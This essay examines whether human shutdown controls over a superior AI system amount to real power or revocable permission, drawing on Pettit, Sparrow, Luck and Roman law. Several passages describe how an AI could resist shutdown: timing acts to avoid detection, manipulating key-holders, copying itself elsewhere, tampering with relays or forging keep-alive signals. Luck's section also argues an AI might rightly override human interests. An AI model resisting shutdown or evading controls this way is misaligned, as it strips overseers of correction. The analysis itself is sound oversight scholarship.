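# Shutdown controls that work only while a superior AI system permits them

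## What it takes to hold a shutdown control

A shutdown control is any means by which people can stop an AI system. Factories have long had emergency stops, and engineers have to check whether the button, wiring and relay will work when needed. An AI system adds another difficulty because it may be able to foresee that someone is about to press the button, talk that person out of it, or disconnect the wire. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a switch over such a system gives people a power of their own or only a permission that the system can withdraw.

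Suppose that three officials each keep a key to a panel, and that turning any two of the keys cuts the power to the servers on which an AI system runs. No official can stop the system alone, in a panic or for a bribe, and the panel still works if one of them falls ill. In each of twenty drills, two officials turned their keys and the system stopped. The officials may well control the system, but the drills are much weaker evidence of this than they seem.

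Lawmakers in the United States were drafting powers of this general kind in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In November the Governor of California put forward recommendations that would give the state a similar emergency power (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Much of the debate concerns authority among people: who may order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Frazier finds all of this dangerously unclear in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). The three officials already have the authority, the panel and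 an agreed procedure, so the remaining issue is their relation to the machine.

### Off-switches, tripwires and keys

The officials' panel is an off-switch, meaning the system runs until somebody acts to stop it. In September 2026, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quoted Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but a global one is almost impossible.

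A tripwire is a monitor that automatically stops a system when it detects a forbidden act or state. No one has to be watching when it fires, but people still decide beforehand what to forbid and where to put the detectors, and afterwards whether to start the system again.

A human-held key is a secret or physical token without which the system cannot start, continue or take a given step. The officials' keys described so far only unlock an off-switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gave Hall the example of data-centre chips that would stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. The three officials could rebuild their panel this way, with each sending a signal every minute and the chips running only while at least two signals arrived. Any two officials could still stop the system, now by not sending their signals.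 Cutting the cable that carries the signals would also stop the system, whereas cutting the cable to an off-switch leaves it running. The drawback is that the officials must send signals every minute for years. In practice a machine will do this for them, and stopping the system will then mean interrupting a routine.

Each of these devices needs a person who knows when to act, is free to decide, and has a working link to the machine. With a tripwire, the knowledge is built into the detector in advance, and a person decides only at the restart. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly the same list of what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It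 excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, which seem to give a person influence over the system but make no real difference to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework for human oversight, adds coordination wherever several people share the responsibility. The three officials need this too, because one who knows that the system must stop cannot stop it unless she can get a second to agree and to reach the panel in time.

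### Prediction, manipulation and preemption

A system that wanted to keep running could attack any of these needs, and a different method suits each.

A system that can predict the officials can avoid a shutdown by controlling what they know and when they know it. Suppose it has read their correspondence, their calendars and the record of the drills. It can then estimate which acts would make them turn their keys. For example, they would object to one enormous transfer of data but not to ten thousand small ones, and over a long weekend only one of them is within reach of the panel. So the system acts in small steps, or during the weekend, and the officials never see a reason to turn their keys. This can happen even though the officials are honest and alert by ordinary standards, no one has told them anything false, and the keys and panel are in good order.

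Manipulation changes the decision itself. In this case the officials have noticed something, and two of them are on the way to the panel. The system tells one that a colleague has already looked into the matter, and shows the other a forecast of hospitals losing power if the servers go down. It only needs to persuade two of the three officials to hold back, because one key is useless alone. But the forecast may be true. If an official holds back because a shutdown really would endanger patients, she has responded to a good reason, and it would be odd to say that anyone had tampered with her judgement. People can also have their own reasons to leave a switch alone. Hall reports Vermeer's opinion that there are incentives not to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, since a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. The fact that a control goes unused is therefore weak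 evidence of manipulation.

A system preempts a control by making it useless before anyone tries to use it. The system might copy itself to servers that the panel does not control, or alter the relay so that the indicator lamp goes out but the power stays on. If the officials then saw the danger and freely decided to turn their keys, the system would keep running. Their keys would have become a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense, possibly months earlier. Keep-alive signals are harder to preempt, because cutting the link would itself shut the system down. The system would have to forge the signals or modify the chips so that they no longer wait for them. It could also manipulate the officials into continuing to send the signals.

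Requiring two keys out of three gives some protection against an opposing system. Suppose the system can neutralise any one official with probability *p*, by deceiving her or by acting while she is away, and that its success with one official doesn't affect its chances with the others. It must neutralise at least two of the three, so it defeats the panel with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.1, that is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single key-holder. If *p* is 0.9, it is 97.2 per cent, compared with 90. The panel is therefore safer than a single key-holder only when *p* is below 0.5. The assumption of independence is also generous, because if all three officials read the same dashboard, one false reading reaches all of them at once. Nor does the calculation cover preemption, since if the system has already disabled the relay, the shutdown will fail however many officials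 turn their keys.

### Enforceable and permitted controls

The drills did not test whether the control would work if the system opposed its use. A counterfactual test covers this case by supposing that the system's aim changes so that it opposes the control's use, while its abilities and its access to the world stay the same. If the control would still work, it is enforceable. If it works only because the system does not oppose its use, it is a permitted control.

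The control should count as working only if the system would stop whenever the officials, if they understood what was going on, would want it to stop. It isn't enough that the system stops once two officials have turned their keys. By that test, the control would look enforceable even with a system that relied on prediction, because no one would ever turn a key and so the panel would never fail.

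While the system cooperates, an enforceable control and one that works only with the system's permission behave identically. Twenty successful drills are decent evidence that the wiring works, because a panel that failed more than about 14 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all twenty. But the drills don't change the odds between the two kinds of control, since a cooperative system would make success equally likely with either. According to CalMatters, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the California recommendations would make developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, but a demonstration with a cooperative model is another drill. The Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports a more demanding requirement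 in the same proposals, under which independent bodies would periodically check that advanced models cannot resist shutdown or copy their components to other servers. Such a check would at least address what happens when a model does not cooperate.

Under the definition, whether a switch is enforceable or permitted depends on the system it controls. If the officials' servers run a chess program with no network access and no output except chess moves, the panel is enforceable, because the program cannot affect the relay or write to an official, however well it plays. If the servers instead run a system that drafts the officials' briefings and administers the building's network, the panel may be a permitted control, even with the same keys and the same spotless record. A software update could make this change overnight without anyone touching the panel.

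A superior system is one that can predict, manipulate or preempt the officials who hold the switch well enough to defeat the control if it tried. Superiority is a matter of degree. Officials keep nearly all of their power over a system that would succeed once in a hundred attempts and very little over one that would succeed ninety-nine times, with no obvious point at which control turns into permission. Superiority also varies by domain. A system may be more persuasive than any human but have no route to the relay, so officials who decide without listening to it can still stop it. Another may control the network completely but understand people poorly. A control can therefore come to depend on a system's permission even if the system's general intelligence does not exceed the human level, because superiority at a single point on which the control depends may be enough.

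### From Minsky to Bostrom, and five answers

The worry that people could lose control to computers predates any machine that could justify it. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach visited the Stanford Research Institute for *Life* magazine to see a wheeled robot that could push a block off a platform. His article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), also quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back: "We would survive at their sufferance." To have something at another's sufferance is to have it because the other has not objected.

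Darrach had made the obvious reply that one could unplug the computer. Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would then have the country at their mercy. Both points hold even if the computer does nothing, because people would know how to unplug it and be able to, but the harm to their country would be too great. Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, which was badly wrong, but his argument about the plug does not depend on the date.

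Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated the question more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He classed tripwires as a method of "capability control", which limits what a system can do, rather than a method that shapes its goals. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, a tripwire may test a system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing, and designers may add "honey pots", temptations that lead a misbehaving system to reveal itself. One of Bostrom's examples is a network socket that appears to lead to the internet but leads to a shutdown switch. He valued tripwires as a safeguard during development but thought it very doubtful that they could constrain a full superintelligence, because people could hardly be sure that it would find no way around a human-made device. He added that, even with weak systems, a tripwire that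 works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on after it fires.

Suppose the three officials' panel is a permitted control. Is it still a form of human power? There are five main answers. The first and harshest is that the officials hold a revocable grant, a power that lasts only as long as another party allows. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from Minsky's remark and uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as the absence of domination to conclude that people in this position are unfree however well the machine treats them. The second is that permission from a reliably kind system is good enough, because it gives people everything they wanted a switch for. The third is that the system's deference is itself a form of human control if people built it in. The fourth is that control over stronger parties has always rested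 on their consent, so the officials are no worse off than a civilian government with an army. The fifth is that some shutdown controls don't depend on the system's permission, because people can keep them out of its reach. Brian Clegg, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, bluntly argued that people can pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

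## The view that a permitted control is a revocable grant

Roman writers counted a slave as unfree even if a kind master let him do whatever he liked. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, developed this idea into the theory of freedom that Sparrow relies on. That theory is the basis for saying that the three officials hold their panel only as a revocable grant.

### Domination without interference

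In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in three clauses. One party dominates another to the extent that (1) it is able to interfere with the other, (2) its interference would be arbitrary, and (3) the interference would affect particular choices open to the other. The first clause requires only a capacity, so a master who never interferes still dominates. The third ties domination to particular choices. An employer may dominate a clerk in what she says about politics but have no power to interfere in whom she marries.

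The middle clause has needed the most revision. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when one party can choose it at pleasure and nothing forces that party to track the interests of the person affected, as that person sees them. A year earlier he had written "with impunity and at will", which Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, considers the clearest wording. "Arbitrary" can suggest bad or unjustified interference, and then a wise and fair master would seem not to dominate his slaves. By *On the People's Terms* (2012) Pettit had moved to "uncontrolled", meaning that the person who suffers the interference does not control it. Pettit (2026), in the seminar paper *Domination and Subordination*, insists that "arbitrary" only ever had the descriptive sense of "unchecked". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the absence of control or limitation recurs in many theories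 of domination. The later wording also sets a stricter test for a machine. A system that always served people's interests might count as non-dominating on a loose reading of the 1997 clause, but under the later one it would still dominate people unless they controlled its interference themselves.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the idea by adapting Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom as a matter of how many doors are open. Suppose that all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at his discretion. A woman walks through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her, so Pettit says that he has "standby" control over her choice. A husband may be in this position where law or custom gives him powers that his wife lacks. Even if he wishes he didn't have them, she still depends on his continued goodwill.

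Pettit counts as interference not only force but also removing an option, replacing it with one that carries a penalty, and misrepresenting it. A superior system could remove the officials' option to stop the servers by altering the relay, replace it with a harmful one by arranging for hospitals to lose power too, or misrepresent it by falsely assuring an official that a colleague is already handling the matter. A system that could do these things at will has standby control over the officials' choice whether to turn their keys, even while it leaves the panel alone.

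Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough measure of whether people have enough protection. Free people can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person may be free, and defiance doesn't make a slave free. The test doesn't require perfect security, since social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the powerful.

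Suppose the officials are drafting a recommendation to replace their system with a rival's, and the system can read the draft. If it can both void the panel and harm them in other ways, they have a reason to soften the wording, even if it has never punished anyone for a report. Sparrow predicts that people would pander to such an AI on a large scale, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. He bases this on the experience of people who live under someone else's whim, including many women and many employees. Their experience is fair evidence about human masters, but it is less certain that people would behave the same way towards a machine that had never shown displeasure. The eyeball test doesn't depend on whether they would.

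### Sparrow's argument, applied to the switch

Sparrow says that he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligent machines are coming. His argument is about what would follow if they came. It runs roughly like this:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests.
2. A superintelligent system could defeat human attempts to limit its power.
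3. Benevolence would not remove this ability.
4. Consulting people would not remove it either.
5. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they could check it.
6. So people who lived alongside even a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Sparrow takes premise 2 from the writers on superintelligence he is criticising, and calls it an article of faith among them. They worry about making AI friendly because they think nobody could restrain it, so they can't consistently drop the premise when the AI is friendly. In the officials' case the premise is narrower and true by definition, since a superior system is one that could defeat their panel if it tried.

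Premise 3 makes the same point as the kindly master example. If the system leaves the panel alone because it cares about the officials and respects their judgement, that explains why the panel works, but it doesn't prevent the system from interfering with the relay. Sparrow makes one exception, for a system designed so that it could never want to act against people, though he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

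Sparrow uses Premise 4 to answer a more tempting proposal, that an AI might act as an executive and not as a legislature, asking people what they want and then finding the best means to it. He concedes that the proposal has some merit, but he thinks that power must be "hostage to reason", which requires two things. First, the powerful must listen to reasons and justify themselves in terms that people accept. Second, if people remain unconvinced, something must stop the powerful from going ahead. For governments, the last resort is that citizens can overthrow them. Suppose a system asks the three officials every morning whether it should carry on, and shuts down if two of them say no. Ordinarily, their answer settles the matter. This consultation meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the system could stop asking when it expected two of them to say no.

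The off-switch bears directly on premise 5 because people build it to be the check. When citizens say that a court checks their government, they mean a court that the government can't dissolve at will. The officials would like to say the same of the panel, but if the system can void the panel, the panel can't be what limits the system. Adding a second panel to guard the first doesn't change this. If the system can void the second panel too, the officials have gained nothing against it. If it can't, the second panel is an enforceable control, and only that panel limits the system. A switch that the system can void therefore adds no power of its own against the system. It is still useful for other purposes, such as stopping a system that has crashed or misunderstood its instructions and would not resist.

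The argument is strongest for a system that could void the check with almost no difficulty or danger to itself. For Pettit, the degree of domination depends on how difficult and dangerous it would be for an agent to interfere, and the officials' panel may pose some danger even to a superior system. A system that can neutralise any one official nine times in ten still fails against the panel 2.8 per cent of the time. Suppose the system gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. Trying is then a bad bet only if 0.028*L* is greater than 0.972*G*, so the loss must be at least about 35 times the gain. If it can neutralise each official only half the time, it defeats the panel half the time, and any loss greater than the gain makes the attempt a bad bet. In that case, calling the officials' control simply a grant understates it, because it is something between a power and a permission.

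A second limit is that, for Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects people's basic liberties, such as managing their own affairs, speaking, associating with others or moving house. Suppose a system can only run a museum's lights and keep itself running against the curators' wishes. It dominates the curators in one small choice, but they can still look anyone in the eye. The officials are worse off if their system also handles their briefings and the hospitals' power. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues from Pettit's account that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate the citizens of digital societies, because basic liberties increasingly depend on such systems. Where they do, a shutdown switch that the system can void leaves people exposed to its power in much more than the choice to press the switch.

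### Two Roman grants

Roman law had well-developed forms for holding something with another person's permission, and two of them show what such a holder has and lacks. The first is precarium, which the jurist Ulpian defined as something given to a person who begs for it, to use for as long as the giver allows. His verb for "allows", *patitur*, also means "suffers", as in Minsky's "sufferance".

A man who held a field by precarium could farm it, keep the crops and pay nothing. If a stranger threw him off, he could go to the magistrate for an order protecting his possession. But he had no claim against the owner, who could take the field back at any time. The jurist Celsus decided that even an owner's agreement to leave the holder in place until the first of July gave the holder no right to stay against the owner's will.

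Another Roman arrangement, the loan for use, gave the opposite protection. The borrower couldn't get the magistrate's order against strangers, but could defend the lawsuit and win if the lender demanded the thing back before the agreed time. A hold on something can be strong against everyone else and weak against one party. The officials' panel may be like this. It gives them real power over other people, because they can stop the system when a contractor, a rival department or a bribed colleague would prefer to keep it running. Against the system itself, they need something more like the borrower's defence against the lender.

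Precarium may have been more durable in practice than this outline suggests. Rodríguez Martín studies an inscription from Benevento that records the grant of a right over land in precarium, and argues that the arrangement went well beyond the usual picture of a freely revocable favour. People can organise their lives around a permission for years, which shows how much a grant may be worth but not who can end it.

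The second model is peculium, the fund that a master let a slave manage. With it a slave could run a shop, lend money, have other slaves working under him and sometimes save enough to buy his freedom. A successful slave might handle more money than most free citizens, but he was still a slave, and the law treated the whole fund as his master's property, which the master could take back. Unlike the slave, outsiders who traded with him could sue the master up to the value of the fund, and the master couldn't avoid liability by fraudulently emptying it.

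A generous system could likewise let the officials do more. It might allow finer controls, let the officials pause some of its tasks and not others, and accept an annual vote on whether to keep it. These powers could be very useful to them, but would not make the panel more secure against the system, just as a larger peculium gave the slave no better claim against his master.

Both models differ from the shutdown panel in one respect. The Roman owner had a right to take back his field or his slave's fund, but the system has no right to the panel. The officials' own side designed and paid for it, so a system that disabled the relay would be interfering with property that wasn't its own. The word "grant" is therefore accurate about who could end the officials' power but misleading about where that power came from. Defenders of built-in deference put great weight on this difference. For Pettit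 and Sparrow it is irrelevant, because domination depends on what the stronger party can do, regardless of what it is entitled to do.

### Why better institutions may not help

Reform is the usual remedy when a human institution dominates people, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that it would work for a far more capable machine. He imagines a society that gives a superintelligent system a limited job, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. The society's constitution lets human institutions suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate must be renewed regularly. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, so that any failures he finds aren't due to bad intentions.

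Such a society needs corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Rost finds this the most paradoxical of his requirements, since the system would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. He sees three routes to it. The system might truly value accepting the constraints, but that only restates the problem of aligning it with human wishes. Its architecture might make circumvention impossible, which nobody has yet demonstrated at that level of capability. Or it might lack the ability to circumvent the constraints, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost adds a possible fourth route, in which the system concludes that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, and so endorses its own correction. He leaves open whether this is a new route or a variant of the first.

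The officials have a permitted control if the system stops because it values stopping or has reasoned its way to deference. They have an enforceable control if an unbreakable architecture makes the system stop or if it lacks the ability to resist. Since a superior system would have that ability, anyone who wants both such a system and an enforceable control can rely only on the architecture.

Rost's nearest historical parallel to corrigibility is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that a dictator was not overwhelmingly more capable than his fellow citizens, lived among people who expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he didn't. A central bank is a modern example. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question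 its governors, replace them or change its mandate, so the other checks still work if one is weak. With a superintelligent system, Rost argues, the checks fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves.

This is why he thinks the standard republican remedy "loses its target". Reformers can restructure oversight, narrow a mandate or dismiss officials, but none of these closes a gap in capability. Suppose that, after a scare, the government appoints two more officials and requires three keys out of five. A system with an independent 90 per cent chance of neutralising each official now defeats the panel 99.1 per cent of the time, up from 97.2. The reform has made matters slightly worse, although it would have helped against a weaker opponent.

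However, Rost's conclusion is too broad if it means that a capability gap is enough for domination. Pettit's definition requires a capacity to interfere, which even a very able system may lack, like the chess program that has no route to the relay. Rost's case is different because he gives his system wide abilities and a role in government. Even there, the republican remedy might still apply if reformers used it to remove the system's access to the panel rather than merely add people to watch it. Rost allows that structural constraints might provide a basis for non-domination if they were strong enough to work regardless of the system's abilities. His argument counts heavily against oversight committees and extra signatures, but much less against rules about what a system may be connected to.

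### Whether a machine can be a master

The argument so far has treated the system as something like a master. Hamilton reports an objection from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who hold that algorithms have no will or intentions and so cannot dominate anyone. They think rule by algorithm might even reduce domination, since it leaves less to the discretion, moods and prejudices of human officials. But they add that if a bank, for instance, uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may just pass on the will of its makers.

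Pettit agrees that only an agent can dominate. A drought may leave a farmer with few choices, but it doesn't dominate him. Yet Pettit's standard for agency is modest. A system qualifies if it can reliably bring about some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He applies this standard to town councils and teams of lifesavers as well as to individuals. He also separates agents that make new plans for whatever turns up from those that only carry out ready-made plans for a limited set of situations. A script that restarts a server after every power cut is at most an agent of the limited kind. A system that reads the officials' calendars and devises a way round their panel is making new plans. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a similar test. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that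 can choose between alternatives and control what it does. He doesn't require its algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable.

A superior system comes close to passing both tests by definition, because it could defeat the control if it tried, and only an agent can try. Pettit's account also requires an agent to be aware of its means of interfering before it has a power of interference in the strict sense. Suppose a system has network permissions that would let it disable the relay, but doesn't know the relay exists. It doesn't yet dominate the officials. It would begin to dominate them when it found the wiring diagram, even though neither the panel nor the system's permissions had changed.

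Suppose, though, that Sparks and Jayaram are right about some very capable system, and it has no will, but its training has left it with a tendency to work around interruptions. "Grant" would be the wrong word, since nobody is granting anything, but the officials still couldn't rely on their panel. If the developer can change how the system responds to the panel, whatever control the officials have depends on the developer's permission. This fits Pettit's view that impersonal arrangements can expose people to domination by other agents. The objection may change who the master is, or leave the officials without one, but it doesn't give them power over the system in either case.

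### Inferiority or domination

Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, rejects the diagnosis more fundamentally. In *The Pecking Order* (2023) he argues that people rightly resent slavery and caste for ranking one person below another, and that republicans have mistaken this inferiority for exposure to another's will. His account of subordination, as Pettit quotes and explains it, differs from domination in ways that matter for machines. One person may subordinate another by having power over them, but also by having more power over third parties or more unearned regard. The parties must also register the difference, for example because the stronger exercises or welcomes the power, or because the weaker submits to it. Finally, subordination holds only between individual human beings, and Kolodny thinks it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body such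 as the state.

It seems to follow that nobody could be subordinate to an AI system, unless such systems came to count as persons. The officials' complaint would then have to be against the people who run the system, just as Kolodny says that the state, once we strip away the robes and badges, is other people. That would be a useful correction where a company runs the system and can overrule it. But if the company's staff couldn't stop the system either, everyone would be equally unable to turn it off, and there would be no human superior to complain about. On this view, nothing would then be wrong, even though Sparrow would consider the situation slavery.

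Kolodny also criticises the republican view itself for focusing on what might happen in some merely possible world, when people should care about how others actually treat them. Following Thomas Simpson, he adds that on this view domination would be everywhere, since enough of a person's neighbours could always band together against them.

Pettit replies by distinguishing two cases. In the first, it is possible *for* an agent who is already present to interfere with you, because the agent has the power now and needs only to change its mind. In the second, it is only possible *that* such an agent will come along, which is a risk worth worrying about only so far as it is probable. So a system that could void the panel this afternoon already dominates the officials, while a system with no route to the relay does not, even if a careless software update might give it one next month. The officials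 should guard against that update, but they hold a real power until it happens.

Pettit also denies that words such as "master" and "servitude" refer mainly to rank. People under a despot, he says, surely complain first of being vulnerable to his power, and only then of ranking below him. He illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Nora's trouble is subordination, Torvald's complete goodwill is enough to cure it, perhaps along with some regret about the power that the law gives him. But his goodwill would not end domination, because Nora would still need a different law. Pettit also finds it awkward that, if subordination is the trouble, people who fail to shake off a submissive attitude are partly to blame, since they could end it by refusing to submit. However defiant the three officials were towards their system, it could still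 disconnect their panel.

Pettit doesn't claim that this refutes the ideal of non-subordination. He thinks slavery and caste are wrong for several reasons, so supporters of either theory can find in them the wrong they object to. For a shutdown control, his theory is more useful because the officials need to know whether their keys would work if the system resisted, and that doesn't depend on rank.

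Pettit says that someone under another's power has two grounds for concern, the chance of interference and the power itself, and that the second remains however small the chance becomes. He doesn't say how much it matters once the chance is close to zero. The question seldom arises with human masters, because nobody has met one whose goodwill was beyond doubt. If a machine's goodwill could be beyond doubt, someone might accept every step of Sparrow's argument and still not mind the domination very much. Morgan Luck, in a reply to Sparrow, argues that such domination might not be so bad.

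## The view that a reliably kind system's permission is good enough

There are two arguments that the permission of the three officials' system is good enough if the system is kind and everyone has excellent reason to think it will stay kind. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, political philosophers who have long criticised Pettit, hold that a power takes away very little freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it. Luck accepts that even a kind machine's power would make people less free, but denies that this must be bad. Someone who rejects one argument may still accept the other.

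### Freedom and the probability of interference

Carter and Kramer defend the liberal idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting. Republicans have objected that this idea overlooks the unfreedom of a slave whose kind master never interferes. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) reply that it does not, because liberals measure a person's freedom by counting each possible interference in proportion to how likely it is that someone would stop her if she tried to act. A master who has never interfered still makes his slave less free, as long as there is some chance that he will.

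Liberals also measure freedom by combinations of actions rather than single ones. Kramer (2010) explains in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that a dominated person may be free to disobey, but not free to disobey and then do whatever the punishment would prevent. Suppose the system would disable the panel only if the officials recommended replacing it with a rival. The officials could send the recommendation or keep working keys, but not both. They have lost that combination even if they never wanted to send the recommendation. So a liberal can also explain what is wrong with having to soften a report.

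The officials' loss now depends on the chance that, if two of them turned their keys, they would find that the system had disabled the panel. If the chance is 0.001, the keys would work 999 times in 1,000, and an ageing relay might easily fail more often. The officials are then almost as free to stop the system as if it had no access to the panel. If the chance is 0.2, they have lost a substantial part of that freedom, even if the system never touches the relay.

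Kramer's example is a man strong enough to exploit everyone around him, but so shy that he never would. Nobody has to adjust their behaviour to his wishes. Kramer thinks this man hardly reduces anyone's overall liberty, and that republicans distort the case by saying he severely curtails it.

Carter and Shnayderman say the slave of such a master is "virtually as free as a non-slave" only if the master is extremely unlikely to interfere in any situation the slave could bring about, to sell him or give him away, or to die without having arranged for his freedom. They call the scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". For a machine, a change of owner or a new version corresponds to the slave's sale or the master's death. If the developer replaces the system every year, and each version has a one in a hundred chance of being one that would disable the panel, the chance of at least one such version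 in ten years is about 9.6 per cent.

The requirement about every situation matters too, because the average failure rate can be low even if the rate is high in the situations for which people build switches. Suppose officials attempt 1,000 shutdowns. In 995 of them, for routine maintenance, the system has no objection and never interferes. In the other five, it believes that the shutdown would do grave harm, and it disables the panel with probability 0.2. The overall probability of failure is 0.001, but it is 0.2 whenever the system and the officials seriously disagree.

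A tiny loss of freedom can also carry a large risk. If a failed shutdown would kill a million people, a 0.001 probability of failure means a thousand expected deaths. The liberal measure was not designed to determine whether such a risk is acceptable.

Republicans reply that the size of the number doesn't matter. According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that their view makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood and contingent fact, and Pettit thinks this doesn't adequately explain why the slave is unfree. The system decides whether the officials' keys work, whether the number is 0.001 or 0.2. The officials could replace a worn relay if that were the source of the 0.001, but if the source is the system's good intentions, the system could raise the number to 0.2 tomorrow by changing its mind. Christian List and Laura Valentini make the related point that a slave can lower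 the chance of interference by keeping his master happy, but that it would be misleading to say this makes him free. Carter and Shnayderman quote this point and attack it.

Carter and Shnayderman answer with the example of a man called Mark, who takes a nap while his wife is in the house and could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. He depends on her goodwill as completely as a slave depends on his master's. If the mere possibility of interference makes the slave unfree, then Mark is unfree too, and so is anyone who eats in a restaurant or waits on a railway platform. On that view, an actual attack couldn't make Mark less free, because he would already have no freedom.

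This is a strong objection to List and Valentini, but Pettit can partly answer it. He counts only powers that someone can use with impunity, and Mark's wife would face prison. The officials are in a worse position than Mark, since it is hard to see who could punish a system that had already disabled its own off-switch. Carter and Shnayderman think Pettit still has a problem, because some group might always take over the state that does the punishing. Pettit's reply to Kolodny applies here too, since such a group does not yet have the power, whereas the officials' system does.

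The two sides usually recommend the same thing in practice. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer as saying that the best way to make oppression unlikely is typically to stop anyone from accumulating the power for it. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the republican and liberal definitions describe one phenomenon or two that tend to occur together. We have to choose between the definitions only when a superior system is reliably kind, with great power but a negligible chance of using it. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, suggests a compromise in which domination makes a person's freedom less valuable but does not reduce it. The officials with a 0.001 chance of failure would then have nearly all the freedom they want, though domination would make it less valuable.

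### Luck's parallel with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building a friendly superintelligence to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Nobody would need to know the odds of a crash before refusing to board. The comparison holds if Sparrow is right that even a friendly machine would be our master.

Luck reads Sparrow as arguing that people should want to be free, so they should want nothing to dominate them, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then applies this argument to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences. Such a being would be perfectly good, because it would know the best thing to do and nothing would keep it from doing it. Every reason Sparrow gives for thinking that a friendly machine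 would dominate people also applies to God. God's goodness would not remove the power to interfere. People could not overthrow God, however often God consulted them, and they could not look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow also doubts that a machine unable to want to harm people would be a real agent. But a perfectly good God can't have immoral desires either, and few philosophers conclude that God would not be an agent.

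Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck expects many people to find this unwelcome, including some who don't believe in God but would like God to exist. They have to reject one of the premises, and he suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be free. This objection won't persuade people who are content to hope that God does not exist, so Luck also imagines an alien civilization that could interfere with humanity whenever it liked but is so wise and benevolent that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilization existed. But people who build a superior system create their own master, and wanting to do that is not quite the same as being glad that a benevolent master already exists.

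A more serious weakness of the parallel is that God is good by definition, while a machine is good only if its engineers succeeded. Even if domination by a perfectly good being would be harmless, the officials would still have to ask how likely their system is to be good, so they would still need Carter and Kramer's probabilities. Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be wise, and he isn't particularly confident that one would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

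### Optimal freedom

Luck doubts that people should want complete freedom, and explains why by comparing two futures. In the first, humanity builds a friendly AI that can't act against human interests. New technologies make people decadent and fearful, despite the AI's efforts. To protect their luxury, they attack every civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one, and eventually they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same until the attacks, but the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops them.

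Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, meaning as free as they can be under a dominator who would interfere only when it was right. Such a dominator would not prevent every wrong, because interference reduces freedom. In Luck's examples, it would let a parent scold a child too harshly but would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

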